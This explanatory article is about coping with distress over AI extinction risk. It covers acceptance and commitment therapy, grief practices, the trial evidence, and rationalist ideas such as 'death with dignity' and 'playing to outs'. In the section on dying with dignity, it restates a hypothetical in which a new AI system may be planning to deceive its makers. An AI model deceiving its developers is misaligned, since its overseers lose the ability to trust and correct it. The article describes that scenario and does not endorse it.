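# Coping practices and psychological support for people distressed by AI risk

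## AI risk distress and the main kinds of coping

AI risk distress is the fear, grief, guilt or hopelessness that some people feel because they believe artificial intelligence may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The belief rests on an argument that some AI researchers accept and others dismiss: companies may build systems far more capable than people, nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems pursue the goals their makers intend (the alignment problem), and people might be unable to stop a system that pursued other goals. The distress ranges from background unease to panic and is not a diagnosis.

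Dread is the easiest form of AI risk distress to find in writing. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected posts from two Reddit forums between 2023 and 2025. One user had felt "genuinely terrified" after following expert discussion of AI risk, had begun to question their own existence, and panicked at the thought of dying young. People also grieve for losses that have not happened. A parent may mourn the adulthood they no longer expect their child to have, or a student may mourn a career. Guilt tends to affect people who think they could help and suspect they are doing too little. Ordinary planning also gets harder, because people save for a pension, start a long degree or decide to have children on the assumption that they have decades ahead of them.

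A comment on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, an April 2022 post on the internet forum LessWrong, combined guilt with planning. The commenter, a layperson who had read the forum for years, had gathered from it that they were going to die and that they should quit their job and borrow money for an advanced degree in machine learning. They had no way to judge whether any of this was true.

People who debate AI risk often state their P(doom), which is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people who quote the same figure may have different events or dates in mind. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, finds the prediction of extinction preposterous, yet allows that his own P(doom) is above zero if the term also covers humanity losing power to machines. A person's estimate also doesn't determine how distressed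 they are. Someone at 20% may sleep soundly and have no AI risk distress, while someone at 5% is distressed enough to lose sleep.

Most of the advice written specifically for this distress comes from three overlapping communities. Rationalists, who gather around LessWrong, try to reason carefully and to treat their beliefs as probabilities. Effective altruists try to work out where a donation or a career will do the most good, and many have settled on AI risk. The AI safety community does technical or policy work on the problem. Their advice is often written as if the reader is comfortable with probabilities and could plausibly change jobs to help. The commenter on LessWrong was not an expert and had no obvious way to become one.

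### Fears about jobs and chatbots

Journalists use "AI anxiety" for almost any worry about AI, and most of these worries are not about extinction. In *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, Blashki (2026) describes a range of worries, including work, surveillance, misinformation and education. Blashki writes that most people don't worry about an AI apocalypse day to day, but that these fears surface when a story about AI behaving unpredictably makes the news.

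Fear of losing a job is far easier to measure. According to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a 2024 American Psychological Association report found that 41% of American workers, and 50% of younger workers, worried that AI would make their jobs obsolete. The fear can extend well beyond income. In Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*, the psychologist Elaine Ryan reports hearing people ask what they have to offer that AI lacks. Such questions are "existential" because they concern the point of one's life. In AI safety, the same word refers to whether humanity survives, and articles on AI anxiety switch between the two meanings without explanation.

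The difference matters because it affects which remedies help. Ryan advises anxious people to stop avoiding AI and approach it slowly. This may well help someone who feels outclassed by AI, but getting used to a chatbot gives much less comfort to someone who expects a later system to kill their children.

Using chatbots can cause a different kind of distress. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines anxiety, loneliness and grief in online communities after companies remove or alter AI companions, which users may experience as the loss of a relationship. Zhu and colleagues studied two forums, one focused on the dangers of AI and the other on chatbot addiction. They collected 2,428 posts, and their table of themes covers 1,185 of them, with 146 under alignment and existential risk and 176 under addiction and dependency. Fear was higher in the group of themes that included existential risk,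 while sadness and disgust were higher in the group about compulsive use. The post counts don't show how common either problem is among the public, because language models sorted the posts and people join such forums when something already troubles them.

Researchers do not always separate AI risk distress from other distress related to AI. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a classification of AI harms drawn from social media commentary, separates chatbot dependence and grief for lost companions from other distress, but it groups existential threat with career displacement. Counts that combine the two cannot show how many people have AI risk distress. Some people experience all of these problems at once.

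### From a forum to the evening news

Much of the specific advice goes back to a few weeks in the spring of 2022. On 1 April Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, published an essay on LessWrong in which he treated survival as very unlikely and proposed "death with dignity" as a way to carry on. Several laboratories announced impressive results at about the same time. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* describes the calls to raise the alarm that followed, along with proposals for coping with the belief that survival was unlikely, people's decisions to enter the field, and a surge of posts about AI. It advised readers to form an independent view, be gentle with themselves and do nothing rash, and noted that even the people who expected advanced AI soonest thought it was years away, not weeks.

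Concern then spread well beyond the forum. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Advice for general readers also appeared. Soon after the European Union approved a draft of its AI Act, Okamoto's *Worried About AI?* compared "AI-nxiety" with eco-anxiety and suggested that worried people might take some reassurance from governments' willingness to act.

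Two episodes brought the subject to a mass audience in 2026. In February, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published a viral essay called "Something Big Is Happening". The shortened version in Fortune, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), likened the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic upended daily life. It focused on work, warning that nothing done on a computer is safe in the medium term and recommending savings and an hour a day of practice with AI tools. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply also titled *Something big is happening in AI*, called the essay irresponsible. They acknowledged that Shumer had since denied intending to scare people, but thought that opening with a disease that killed millions was bound to scare them.

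The September episode was about survival. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, though that figure is a poor guide to how many people they frightened. The posts were hard to dismiss, partly because Coxon had given up equity to leave, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hamiel answered a week later that the prediction depended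 on technology that does not exist, and that talk of extinction serves the companies as advertising. By October people were raising the subject in therapy, as Coleman (2026) reported in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*.

A frightened reader in the autumn of 2026 could therefore find insiders who confirmed the fear and critics who ridiculed it, and both sounded certain. The LessWrong commenter had struggled with the same problem on a single forum in 2022.

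### Three kinds of coping

*Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter* (Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues, 1986) defines coping as a person's changing efforts, in thought and behaviour, to manage demands that they judge to strain or exceed their resources. Psychologists count these efforts as coping whether or not they work, although the word implies some success in everyday speech. In the psychological sense, heavy drinking and a well-chosen career change are both coping.

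Problem-focused coping means trying to change the situation that causes the distress, as when a programmer retrains to do alignment research. Emotion-focused coping means trying to change or tolerate the distress itself. For example, someone might take a few weeks to absorb upsetting news and let themselves grieve. Folkman and Lazarus built their early work on these two kinds of coping.

Meaning-focused coping came later, from research on chronic stress. Researchers interviewing people who were living with HIV, caregiving or bereaved began asking about good moments that had helped them through the day, and found that these moments mattered. *Positive affect and the other side of coping* reviews the evidence that positive and negative feelings occur side by side during chronic stress, and attributes some of the positive feelings to meaning-focused coping. People who cope this way draw on their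 values and goals, and reappraise their situation, to keep going while the threat remains. For example, a teacher might still expect the worst from AI but keep teaching because the children's lives are worth something now.

Folkman and Lazarus found in 1980 that people used problem-focused coping more when they thought they could change a situation, and emotion-focused coping more when they thought they could not. This does not show which kind works better in each situation. Stanisławski (2019), in *The Coping Circumplex Model*, reports that in situations beyond people's control, some studies linked problem-focused coping with more distress and others with less. With AI risk, people also disagree about whether any one person can affect the outcome. A research engineer at a leading laboratory and a retired nurse may reasonably reach different answers.

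The theory also grew out of research on troubles much smaller than a threat to the whole world. The 1986 study followed 75 married couples in one California county, all white and mostly financially comfortable. In five monthly interviews, each spouse described the most stressful event of the past week.

The kinds also overlap. In their 1980 study, Folkman and Lazarus found both problem-focused and emotion-focused coping in over 98% of the stressful encounters that middle-aged adults described. Critics quoted by Stanisławski point out that making a plan can calm a person as well as advance a solution, and Lazarus later conceded that the distinction had encouraged too simple a picture. The discussion under *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* has the same mixture. Several people offered the frightened commenter careers advice and sources of funding. Another argued that Yudkowsky was an outlier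 even among people who worry about AI. Someone else took comfort from the many generations who had faced war, famine or plague and had also feared losing everything. One reply recommended quitting the job, forgetting about AI risk and enjoying the sunshine.

### Therapies and how researchers test them

Two forms of talking therapy come up repeatedly in advice on distress about global threats. One is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which aims to change the thoughts and behaviour that maintain distress. For example, a therapist might help a client notice that checking AI news every hour brings a few minutes of relief and then more worry. They might then plan a week with less checking to see what happens.

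Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) grew out of the same tradition but puts less emphasis on disputing thoughts. It teaches people to accept painful feelings, which means letting them be there without struggling against them, and to act on their values while they have those feelings. A client can accept their fear of AI, for example, and still campaign hard against the companies that build it.

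Asking clients whether they feel better isn't enough to show that a therapy helps, because people often seek help when they feel worst, perhaps in the week after an alarming resignation from an AI company, and many would feel better a month later anyway. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance, so that the groups are alike on average before treatment starts. If the groups later differ by more than chance would readily produce, the treatment is probably the cause.

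In a trial with a waiting-list control, the comparison group gets the treatment only after researchers have measured the results. This design accounts for changes that happen with time alone, but not for the effects of having a kind listener or expecting to improve. People on a waiting list may also put off helping themselves because they expect treatment. These trials can therefore make a therapy look more effective than it would if compared with another form of attention.

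Researchers usually report the result as an effect size. The one called d is the difference between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average of comparison group − average of treated group) ÷ standard deviation

If the treated group averages 45 on an anxiety scale after treatment, the waiting-list group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10, the groups differ by half a standard deviation, so the effect size d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person is less anxious than about 69% of the waiting-list group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect size depends on what the scale measures, and a treatment may lower anxiety without helping people plan their lives.

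### What to ask of each practice

Because the three kinds of coping overlap, it helps to ask what a piece of advice changes. Re-examining an estimate of how likely doom is changes a belief, and staying off the news changes where attention goes. Other practices leave both unchanged and work on the feeling, or on what the person does next. Advice that promises to change one of these may change another, as when someone joins a campaign to affect policy and mainly finds company.

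Whether advice helps also depends on who receives it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that for some people, especially the young, encountering speculation about AI risk is enough to cause panic and hopelessness. Advice written for a professional who has spent ten years on alignment may be useless or harmful to a frightened sixteen-year-old.

Evidence that a coping practice works varies in strength. An essayist's report that a practice helped is evidence about one person, who may have recovered for other reasons. A survey can show that people who use a practice feel better, but not which came first. A randomised trial can better test whether the practice caused the improvement, but trials on AI fears are scarce or absent, and most of the relevant trials tested treatments for distress about climate change or the pandemic.

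## Accepting painful feelings without giving up on the outcome

In ACT, people accept a painful feeling, not the situation that causes it. Suppose a woman reads about a new AI model and her chest tightens. She can notice the fear without trying to get rid of it, and still finish the letter she is writing to her member of parliament about regulating AI companies.

People who dislike the idea of acceptance often confuse it with resignation, approval or suppression. Resignation means giving up on changing a situation because trying seems pointless. Approval means judging the situation to be good, or at least tolerable. Suppression means pushing a feeling out of mind or hiding it, which can look just like acceptance from the outside. For example, a woman who feels afraid while writing a letter would be resigned if she threw it away. She would be suppressing her fear if she finished the letter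 while insisting to herself that she felt fine.

ACT therapists think that struggling against feelings can be harmful. *Impacts of digital third-wave interventions for adults on wellbeing and mental health* (Gordon, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) lists experiential avoidance, the habit of escaping unwanted thoughts and feelings, among the patterns that keep people from what they value and can prolong their symptoms. Someone who can't bear to feel dread about AI might stop reading the news, then stop seeing a friend who works in software, and eventually refuse to discuss next year's holiday.

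### Ruby's two steps

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply acceptance to AI risk distress. Ruby, a LessWrong writer, had published *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* three years earlier and still stood by its advice, but thought it did too little for people who expect to lose everyone they love within a decade or two. Ruby guesses that humanity's chance of surviving might be 3% or 5%, and compares the feeling to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone is ill. Ruby had recently become a parent and did not know whether the child would reach adolescence.

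The first step is to make room for the emotion. Ruby calls resisting an unpleasant emotion "Struggling" and giving it space "Acceptance". A parent practicing acceptance who feels dread during dinner with their child doesn't argue with the feeling or leave the table. Dread and enjoyment can coexist, so the dinner can still be good, though perhaps slightly worse. People desperate to escape a feeling tend to act badly, so Ruby also recommends learning to pause before responding to an emotion, long enough to ask whether the response would help.

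The second step is to commit to whatever value can still be had. Ruby asks whether you would burn your last thousand dollars if a fire had destroyed the other $999,000 of your million. Some of the remaining value is available now, in meals, music and time with family. Ruby also keeps working for future value, in case one of the pessimistic assumptions is wrong. Ruby still wants to change reality, and accepts only how it feels to live in it.

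Accepting dread so that it will fade is still an attempt to get rid of it, a problem Ruby admits in a companion post, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025). Ruby finds that this sometimes works anyway. It is safer to judge the practice by what the person managed to do on an evening when the dread stayed.

### Which ways of feeling better are allowed

Ruby accepts that people may try to change some feelings rather than put up with them forever. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* gives two main legitimate ways to change an emotion: making one's beliefs more true and changing reality. Ruby later adds remembering the good things that exist alongside the bad. He considers it illegitimate to drift towards a false belief, or to shift attention in a way that makes one worse at dealing with the cause of the feeling. By this standard, a gratitude journal is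 probably fine, while addictive video games are not.

Medication is a harder case because Ruby groups drugs with other ways of shifting attention and doesn't separate prescribed medicine from intoxication. But if the test is whether someone becomes worse at dealing with the problem, an antidepressant that helps them get out of bed easily passes. So does an evening off, since Ruby approves of putting feelings aside for a while and objects to avoiding them all the time.

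Much of this is ordinary ACT. Ruby calls the approach a personal version of ACT and of dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for tolerating distress.

Ruby's approach differs from ACT mainly in how much it matters whether a thought is true. *Validation of the Italian Multidimensional Psychological Flexibility Inventory Short Form (MPFI-24)* (2026) lists the six skills ACT trains as acceptance, defusion, present-moment awareness, self-as-context (seeing oneself as the person who has the thoughts, not as the thoughts), values and committed action. Defusion means noticing a thought as a thought, without having to obey it or settle whether it is true. If a client thinks "we are all going to die", an ACT therapist would mostly want to know how getting caught up in that thought affects the client's life. Ruby wants to know whether the thought is true, and would take a painful truth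 over any comforting falsehood. Correcting a belief in order to change a feeling is closer to CBT.

That concern for truth could keep an anxious person going over the same ground. One commenter thought the guide itself resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), because so much effort went into explaining doom in slightly different ways in the hope that some missing insight would change the feeling. Ruby had already recommended exposure and response prevention to readers who could think of nothing but doom. In this therapy, people face what they fear without performing the ritual that usually relieves it. Ruby would expose them to feelings of doom, while the commenter suggested spending one to five minutes privately making the best case that P(doom) is close to zero.

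Under Ruby's rule, the exercise looks like a step towards believing something false. The commenter answered that believing it for two minutes would do no harm. They also said the standard treatment for OCD is exposure, not ACT, but acknowledged that the two overlap. *Effects of Group‐Based CBT/ERP and ACT on Emotion Dysregulation, Sleep, Anxiety Sensitivity* (2026) describes a similar overlap, in that both treatments encourage people to face unwanted thoughts and feelings without escaping them in the usual ways.

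### Grieving for a future

In *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), Gretta Duleba, who helps people with relationship and sex problems, begins by separating what a person can control from what they can't. Global catastrophes fall mostly into the second group, even for a leading AI researcher. Duleba has three children, and she can barely breathe when she looks directly at her grief that their lives might be cut short. She thinks people who refuse to grieve end up numb.

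Her own practice starts with picturing in detail the future she had expected, including what she loved about it. She reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction, then compares it with the world she now believes in and notices that a few of the differences are a relief. Anger, fear and despair build up and subside. At the worst point she wonders whether she can stand it, and so far she always has. Afterwards she stretches, drinks some water, rests and gets on with her day. Working through a large loss this way takes many sessions.

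Duleba then tells readers to keep striving, but says they can do work unrelated to AI and find meaning in it. Ruby is stricter, and doubts that a good person would quit now and retire to the countryside. A retired nurse with no way to work in AI policy will probably find Duleba's version easier to accept.

In *Deliberate Grieving*, Raymond Arnold (2022) describes a similar practice he developed after a quarrel over Covid rules in his household bubble. He had wanted respected members of his community to judge who was at fault, and he cried when he realized they never would. His process now begins with irritation or fear that he hasn't yet understood. He notices that he is clinging to something, decides to grieve, and works out exactly what he has lost and what the world looks like without it. If the loss was important, there is usually a moment when it sinks in and he can let go.

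When Arnold traces a loss, he sometimes finds that the thing he was clinging to is real and worth preserving, so he doesn't always end up letting go. He prefers the word "grieving" to "letting go", partly because of a remark by Logan Strohl, who thought people confuse letting go with giving up. In Strohl's view, someone who grieves keeps their sense of how much the lost thing was worth.

Grieving can be slow. Arnold spent about an hour with a few friends beside a fire, mostly in silence, and felt that roughly a third of his heavy melancholy about his community and existential risk had lifted. A second ritual the following December brought him most of the way to feeling whole, and a year later he still felt mostly fine. He later thought the essay had oversold his method, because major griefs still took a long time. In *Things I've Grieved* (2024), he describes a major loss that he thought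 he had finished grieving but had not.

Most grief rituals are for losses that have already happened. A parent who puts P(doom) at 20% still expects their child to grow up. If they mourn the child's adulthood as though it were gone, they are acting on a belief they don't hold. They have lost the confidence that their child will be safe, and they can grieve for that without pretending to know what will happen. Arnold planned an essay on grieving in advance under uncertainty but had not written it when he added his later note.

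Some people don't need to grieve, and acceptance doesn't help everyone who tries it. One reader of *Another Way to Be Okay* called grief an avoidable problem and described acceptance as a single step of saying all's well and carrying on. That sounds more like approval, though the reader added that they would still try to stop a catastrophe if they could. Another reader agreed that letting go of control and enjoying the present was probably the best course, but was "still not okay". They envied their wife, who as far as they knew had never heard of these beliefs, and were thinking of leaving the forum for good.

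### Working without hope

Johannes Mayer goes further in *Being at peace with Doom*, which Ruby quotes at length in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*. Mayer argues that a person can work hard to prevent doom while believing it is unavoidable, and still feel at peace. To reach this state, Mayer proposes no longer wanting the sense of doom to go away and no longer clinging to weak reasons for hope. Mayer reports having done so without putting the subject out of mind or redefining success as effort or dignity.

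People can be calm and pessimistic at once, as many people with a terminal illness are on some days. Someone who is pessimistic about AI still has a reason to work on safety if they think their work has a tiny chance of helping, and that reason is just as good on days when they feel no hope. They would have no reason to choose that work over gardening if they were certain that nothing anyone does can make a difference, but few people are that certain.

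Ruby wasn't sure that peace was desirable. It seemed right to feel bad because the world is in a bad way. Ruby wanted to be at peace with the unpleasant feelings but not with the situation. People can practise acceptance whether or not they think peace is desirable, and they don't have to become serene.

### Declining to fall apart

Journalists sometimes ask Eliezer Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. He gave a full answer in December 2025, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. He sees going mad at the end of the world as a stock plot that a good author would avoid, and he declines to write himself that way. He also refuses to make the end of the world a story about his own feelings, and beyond that he simply decides to stay sane.

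He explains the decision with a trick for getting out of bed. Part of the mind, he thinks, holds images that feel like predictions but work as plans. He pictures himself getting up in a few moments, and the picture causes him to move. In the same way, he avoids picturing himself doing something stupid or dramatic when the news gets worse. He doesn't first talk himself into the useful belief that he will stay sane, which he would count as self-deception. He expects that almost nobody else will be able to do this.

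Yudkowsky accepts that a hand on a hot stove hurts no matter what the person expects, and that suffering may sometimes work the same way. If someone does crazy things because their brain makes too little of a neurotransmitter, he thinks medication is probably the easier fix. He calls doing crazy things because the world is ending "a skill issue", meaning that a person might learn to stop, and he doesn't want them to feel guilty for not having learned yet.

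One reader replied that they had no plans to go insane but were "pretty anxious about everyone dying", and that this probably wasn't about being dramatic. They once had trouble sleeping while reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, at bedtime. They hadn't connected the two until their girlfriend did, and they slept well again after they stopped reading it. Another reader thought the advice suited people who do stupid, dramatic things better than people with anxiety, depression or quiet despair.

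Yudkowsky largely agreed. He said that how to avoid feeling terrible while the world ends was an "incredibly different question" on which he was not much of an expert. He said that being less reluctant to spend money had helped him, as had starting a relationship because he thought everyone might die soon and he should have more fun.

Simply telling someone to stop occasionally works. One commenter asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and two weeks later the friend thanked them for helping to cure her. The commenter expected such advice to be profoundly unhelpful to more than 95% of people in her position.

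People don't choose the fear they first feel when they read that a researcher has resigned in alarm. They have more control over what they do next, though how much varies. Someone with mild dread can decide whether to cancel dinner with a friend, but someone having a panic attack has far less choice, and a severely depressed person may need treatment before advice about decisions can help. What people do can also change how they feel later. For example, the reader with the bedtime book could put it away even though they couldn't decide to be calm.

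Ruby and Yudkowsky both think people's choice lies mostly in how they respond to a feeling, but they differ over how much attention it deserves. Ruby would let the feeling stay and attend to it, while Yudkowsky finds his own feelings less interesting than the fate of the world. That seems to suit him, but an anxious person who copies him may only learn to hide the anxiety. A doctoral student in clinical psychology gave anxious readers gentler advice, recommending self-compassion exercises because they don't require a person to see the worry as out of proportion or to change the outside world.

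### Two hard cases

A father might cry most mornings after taking his daughter to school because he doubts she will reach thirty, then go to work, cook dinner, see friends at weekends and sleep reasonably well. Crying every day doesn't mean he has failed at acceptance, since he lets the grief come and it doesn't stop him from being a father to her. The crying would be more worrying if he started to feel that he must cry to prove he cares, or if it began to last into the afternoon. He may also want help simply because the grief hurts, and he can ask for it while he is still functioning.

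Another man might say he has accepted that everyone is going to die. He has left his job and stopped answering friends' messages because he sees no point in either. This is resignation, though he may sound calmer than the father. It may also be avoidance, if colleagues and friends reminded him of a future he can't bear to think about. He has skipped Ruby's second step and is giving up value he could still have. He may also be depressed, and should see a doctor whatever his P(doom) is. Ruby warns that depression makes predictions gloomier, so his certainty about AI could be partly a symptom.

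Leaving a job doesn't by itself show that someone has given up. Duleba tells readers to stop doing things they hate and to stop saving all their enjoyment for retirement. A woman who leaves a job she dislikes to spend more time with her children and friends may be acting on her values. It helps to ask what the person is moving towards, and the man can name only things he has stopped doing.

### What trials of ACT have found

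Arch, Finkelstein and Nealis (2025), in *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT) for Anxiety Disorders*, judge that ACT has a strong foundation in theory and evidence. That evidence comes from people with other problems, and none of the meta-analyses below, which pool results from many trials, studied fears about AI.

The largest and most recent meta-analysis, by Gordon and colleagues, combined 147 randomised trials with 26,391 adults. The trials tested ACT, mindfulness and compassion programmes delivered digitally, such as by app or website. In the 93 trials that measured anxiety, the average effect straight after treatment was g = 0.40 (g is d with a small correction for sample size). At that effect size, the average treated person was less anxious than about 66% of the comparison group. Results varied widely between trials, and effects were smaller when the comparison group also received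 an active programme. The benefit for anxiety was still detectable three to six months later.

Some of those trials enrolled people with medical conditions, whose worries about their health may well be realistic. The effects straight after treatment did not differ significantly between these people, people with mental health problems and healthy volunteers. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who thinks their fear of AI is justified, although a medical condition is a more familiar threat.

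Face-to-face and group treatment also seems to help. *Effects of group Acceptance and Commitment Therapy (ACT) on anxiety* (2022) reports an effect size of g = 0.52 for anxiety across 34 trials. Keulen, Deković and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Transitional-Age Youth*, found a moderate effect across 65 studies with 5,283 people aged 15 to 25, though their outcome measures included wellbeing and coping as well as symptoms.

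How ACT compares with CBT is less clear. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of acceptance- and mindfulness-based interventions* (Haller, Breilmann and colleagues, 2021) covered 23 studies of 1,815 adults with diagnosed anxiety disorders. ACT reduced anxiety in the short term when added to usual care, and did about as well as CBT. Most of the studies gave too little information to judge their risk of bias.

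Xiong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative effectiveness of non-pharmacological interventions for social anxiety disorder in adults*, reached a less favourable result for ACT from 104 trials, using a method that can compare two treatments indirectly through the control groups they share. CBT lowered social anxiety by 0.80 standard deviations relative to controls. ACT lowered it by 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval running from a reduction of 0.69 to an increase of 0.01, so the data are compatible with a useful benefit or with none. CBT lowered social anxiety by 0.46 standard deviations more than ACT did. That advantage may not carry over to distress about AI risk, because CBT for social anxiety often has people test whether others will humiliate them, and people can't test a fear of human extinction in that way.

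All these trials tested whole programmes. Besides accepting painful feelings, people in ACT clarify their values, practise defusion and commit to specific actions, so someone who only accepts the dread is trying one part of what the researchers studied.

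## Death with dignity, playing to outs, and judging oneself by effort

A person who has accepted their dread still has to decide what to aim for. Someone who works on AI safety and expects humanity to die anyway may feel that each day's work is bound to fail. In 2022 and 2023, several writers on LessWrong suggested ways to keep going, some proposing a different goal and others a different standard for judging oneself. Both are forms of meaning-focused coping, because they help people carry on while the threat remains.

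### The case for dying with dignity

In his essay of 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky thought humanity's survival so unlikely that he rounded the chance to 0%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had not solved the alignment problem, and he expected nobody else's approach to work in time. He imagines that researchers studying the insides of neural networks notice that a new system might be planning to deceive its makers. The managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build one that wouldn't deceive them. The evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind, so the managers carry on. Even if two leading companies stopped, he expected a third to cause the same disaster about a year later.

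Yudkowsky's next premise is that people who care only about whether humanity survives get almost no sense of progress from doubling a tiny chance of survival, because the doubled chance is still tiny. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a summary of the argument, lists three ways to deal with this problem. People can change their psychology so that tiny chances motivate them, which seems very hard. They can change their beliefs and decide that something they do will make survival likely. Or they can change their goal, which is Yudkowsky's solution.

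The new goal is to raise humanity's chance of survival by whatever amount one can, and Yudkowsky calls the credit for doing so "dignity". Unlike survival, dignity comes in degrees, so someone can earn a little even in a year when the news is terrible.

Yudkowsky also hints at a more hopeful reason to pursue dignity. His forecast might be wrong in some way that makes the problem easier, but people could take advantage of that only if they had already built up the skills, research teams and habit of honest discussion that also earn them dignity. With enough dignity, perhaps nobody would die at all. He tells readers not to set their hearts on this, because when people misunderstand a new technology, the surprises usually make things harder.

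### Measuring dignity in log odds

Yudkowsky measures dignity on a scale of log odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 50% chance of survival means odds of 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1/99. A logarithm to base 2 counts each doubling of the odds as one unit, called a bit:

dignity gained, in bits = log₂ (odds after ÷ odds before)

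If a project raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2%, the odds slightly more than double, from 1/99 to 2/98, so the project earns about 1.01 bits. A project that raises the chance from 50% to 67% increases the odds from 1 to about 2 and also earns about one bit.

The two projects earn the same dignity, but the first adds one percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds about seventeen. Yudkowsky takes this difference into account when he decides how hard to work. He worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, and partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was taking some time off and thought he could be kind to himself about it.

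The log-odds scale makes no difference to someone choosing between two plans today, because the plan that gives humanity a higher chance of survival also gives it higher log odds. The scale only changes how large the achievement feels. It also can't be used to keep an actual score. A good research paper might raise the chance of survival from 1% to 1.001%, a gain of about 0.0015 bits, and nobody could distinguish that from no effect or a slightly harmful one.

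Speyer raised another problem with very small chances in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, addressed to the audience of a Secular Solstice, a winter gathering with songs and speeches. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger says that something unimaginably bad will happen unless you hand over five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if the threatened harm is large enough, a simple calculation favors paying. Speyer argues that if humanity's odds are so low that they can only be tracked with logarithms, working for survival because the future could be wonderful looks like the same mistake.

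The objection is strong if the odds are one in a trillion, but not if they are 1%. Speyer estimates the risk of a serious crash on a short car journey at about one in a hundred million, and most people still have good reason to wear a seatbelt. Speyer also doubts that clear thinking would lead to such tiny odds, because so much about AI is unknown. A person's best model may give much lower odds than their overall estimate should, because the model could be wrong.

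### Desperate acts and an April Fool's joke

Much of Yudkowsky's essay is about what desperate people should not do. Someone who believes that everyone is about to die might conclude that lying, theft or violence is justified if it could help. Yudkowsky compares this to robbing a bank to feed the poor, which seems like a good idea only to someone who ignores the risk of getting caught and the damage to trust. He expects that unethical schemes to save the world would fail in the same way, and that anyone who tried one would have given up their ethics for nothing.

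One reader replied that if a plan raised the chance of success by as little as one in 100,000, people should carry it out even if it broke moral rules. Another answered that most people misjudge such tiny gains and often mistake a harmful plan for a helpful one. Such mistakes seem especially likely when people are frightened and short of sleep.

Yudkowsky also rules out lying to keep people calm, since nobody could trust the liars later if a real chance to cooperate appeared. He discourages wailing in the streets because it makes concern about AI look foolish, but he allows a breakdown in one's bedroom or with a trusted friend.

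The essay's date confused people. In its last lines, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky says of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might have to say later, and tells the reader to work out what is true. A colleague explained in the comments, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and this last exchange were jokes. Speyer was still unsure how seriously to take the essay and offered dignity to the audience as just "an option". An anxious reader could easily absorb the essay's forecast without seeing the colleague's explanation.

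### Playing to outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, accepted for the sake of argument that humanity is probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But he disliked the name "death with dignity". When he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives, and the phrase made him picture a patient who is peaceful and has stopped fighting. He proposed "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering.

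An out is a card that would save a player who is otherwise going to lose. Suppose a player will lose on her opponent's next turn. Two of the 30 cards left in her deck would win the game at once, so she has just under a 7% chance of drawing one. She could spend this turn limiting the damage and still lose. If she plays to her outs, she keeps the resources those two cards need, even though she will lose more heavily if she draws any of the other 28. A reviewer quoted in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* describes a two-step out, in which a 10% event followed by an independent 30% chance gives the player a 3% chance of winning.

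With AI, nobody knows which cards are in the deck, so Ladish expects people to spend most of their time looking for outs, for example by searching for new alignment methods, recruiting unusually talented researchers, or looking for policies that would slow the race between companies. One reader thought this undermined the metaphor. In that reader's view, people who don't know their outs should learn more about the situation and make generally sensible moves, because the threat may turn out to be less severe than they think, and a gamble that made sense only in desperation would then have made things worse. The reply was that finding outs is no harder than finding ways to increase dignity, since both require some idea of how humanity could win.

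Ladish says his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the connotations differ, but they disagree about hope. Yudkowsky warns readers not to invest their emotions in survival, while Ladish thinks about a glorious future for humanity because it helps him get up in the morning. He thinks a good player can know she will probably lose and still keep looking for a way to win.

Ruby doubts that many people can stay motivated by something they consider very unlikely. Those who seem to manage it may have adopted the goal of playing to their outs as well as possible, which Ruby regards as the same thing as dignity. Ruby also worries that the card-game metaphor encourages people to look for complete plans when smaller efforts, such as talking to governments or learning how AI systems work internally, would leave humanity better off. If so, the choice of words could affect the strategy after all.

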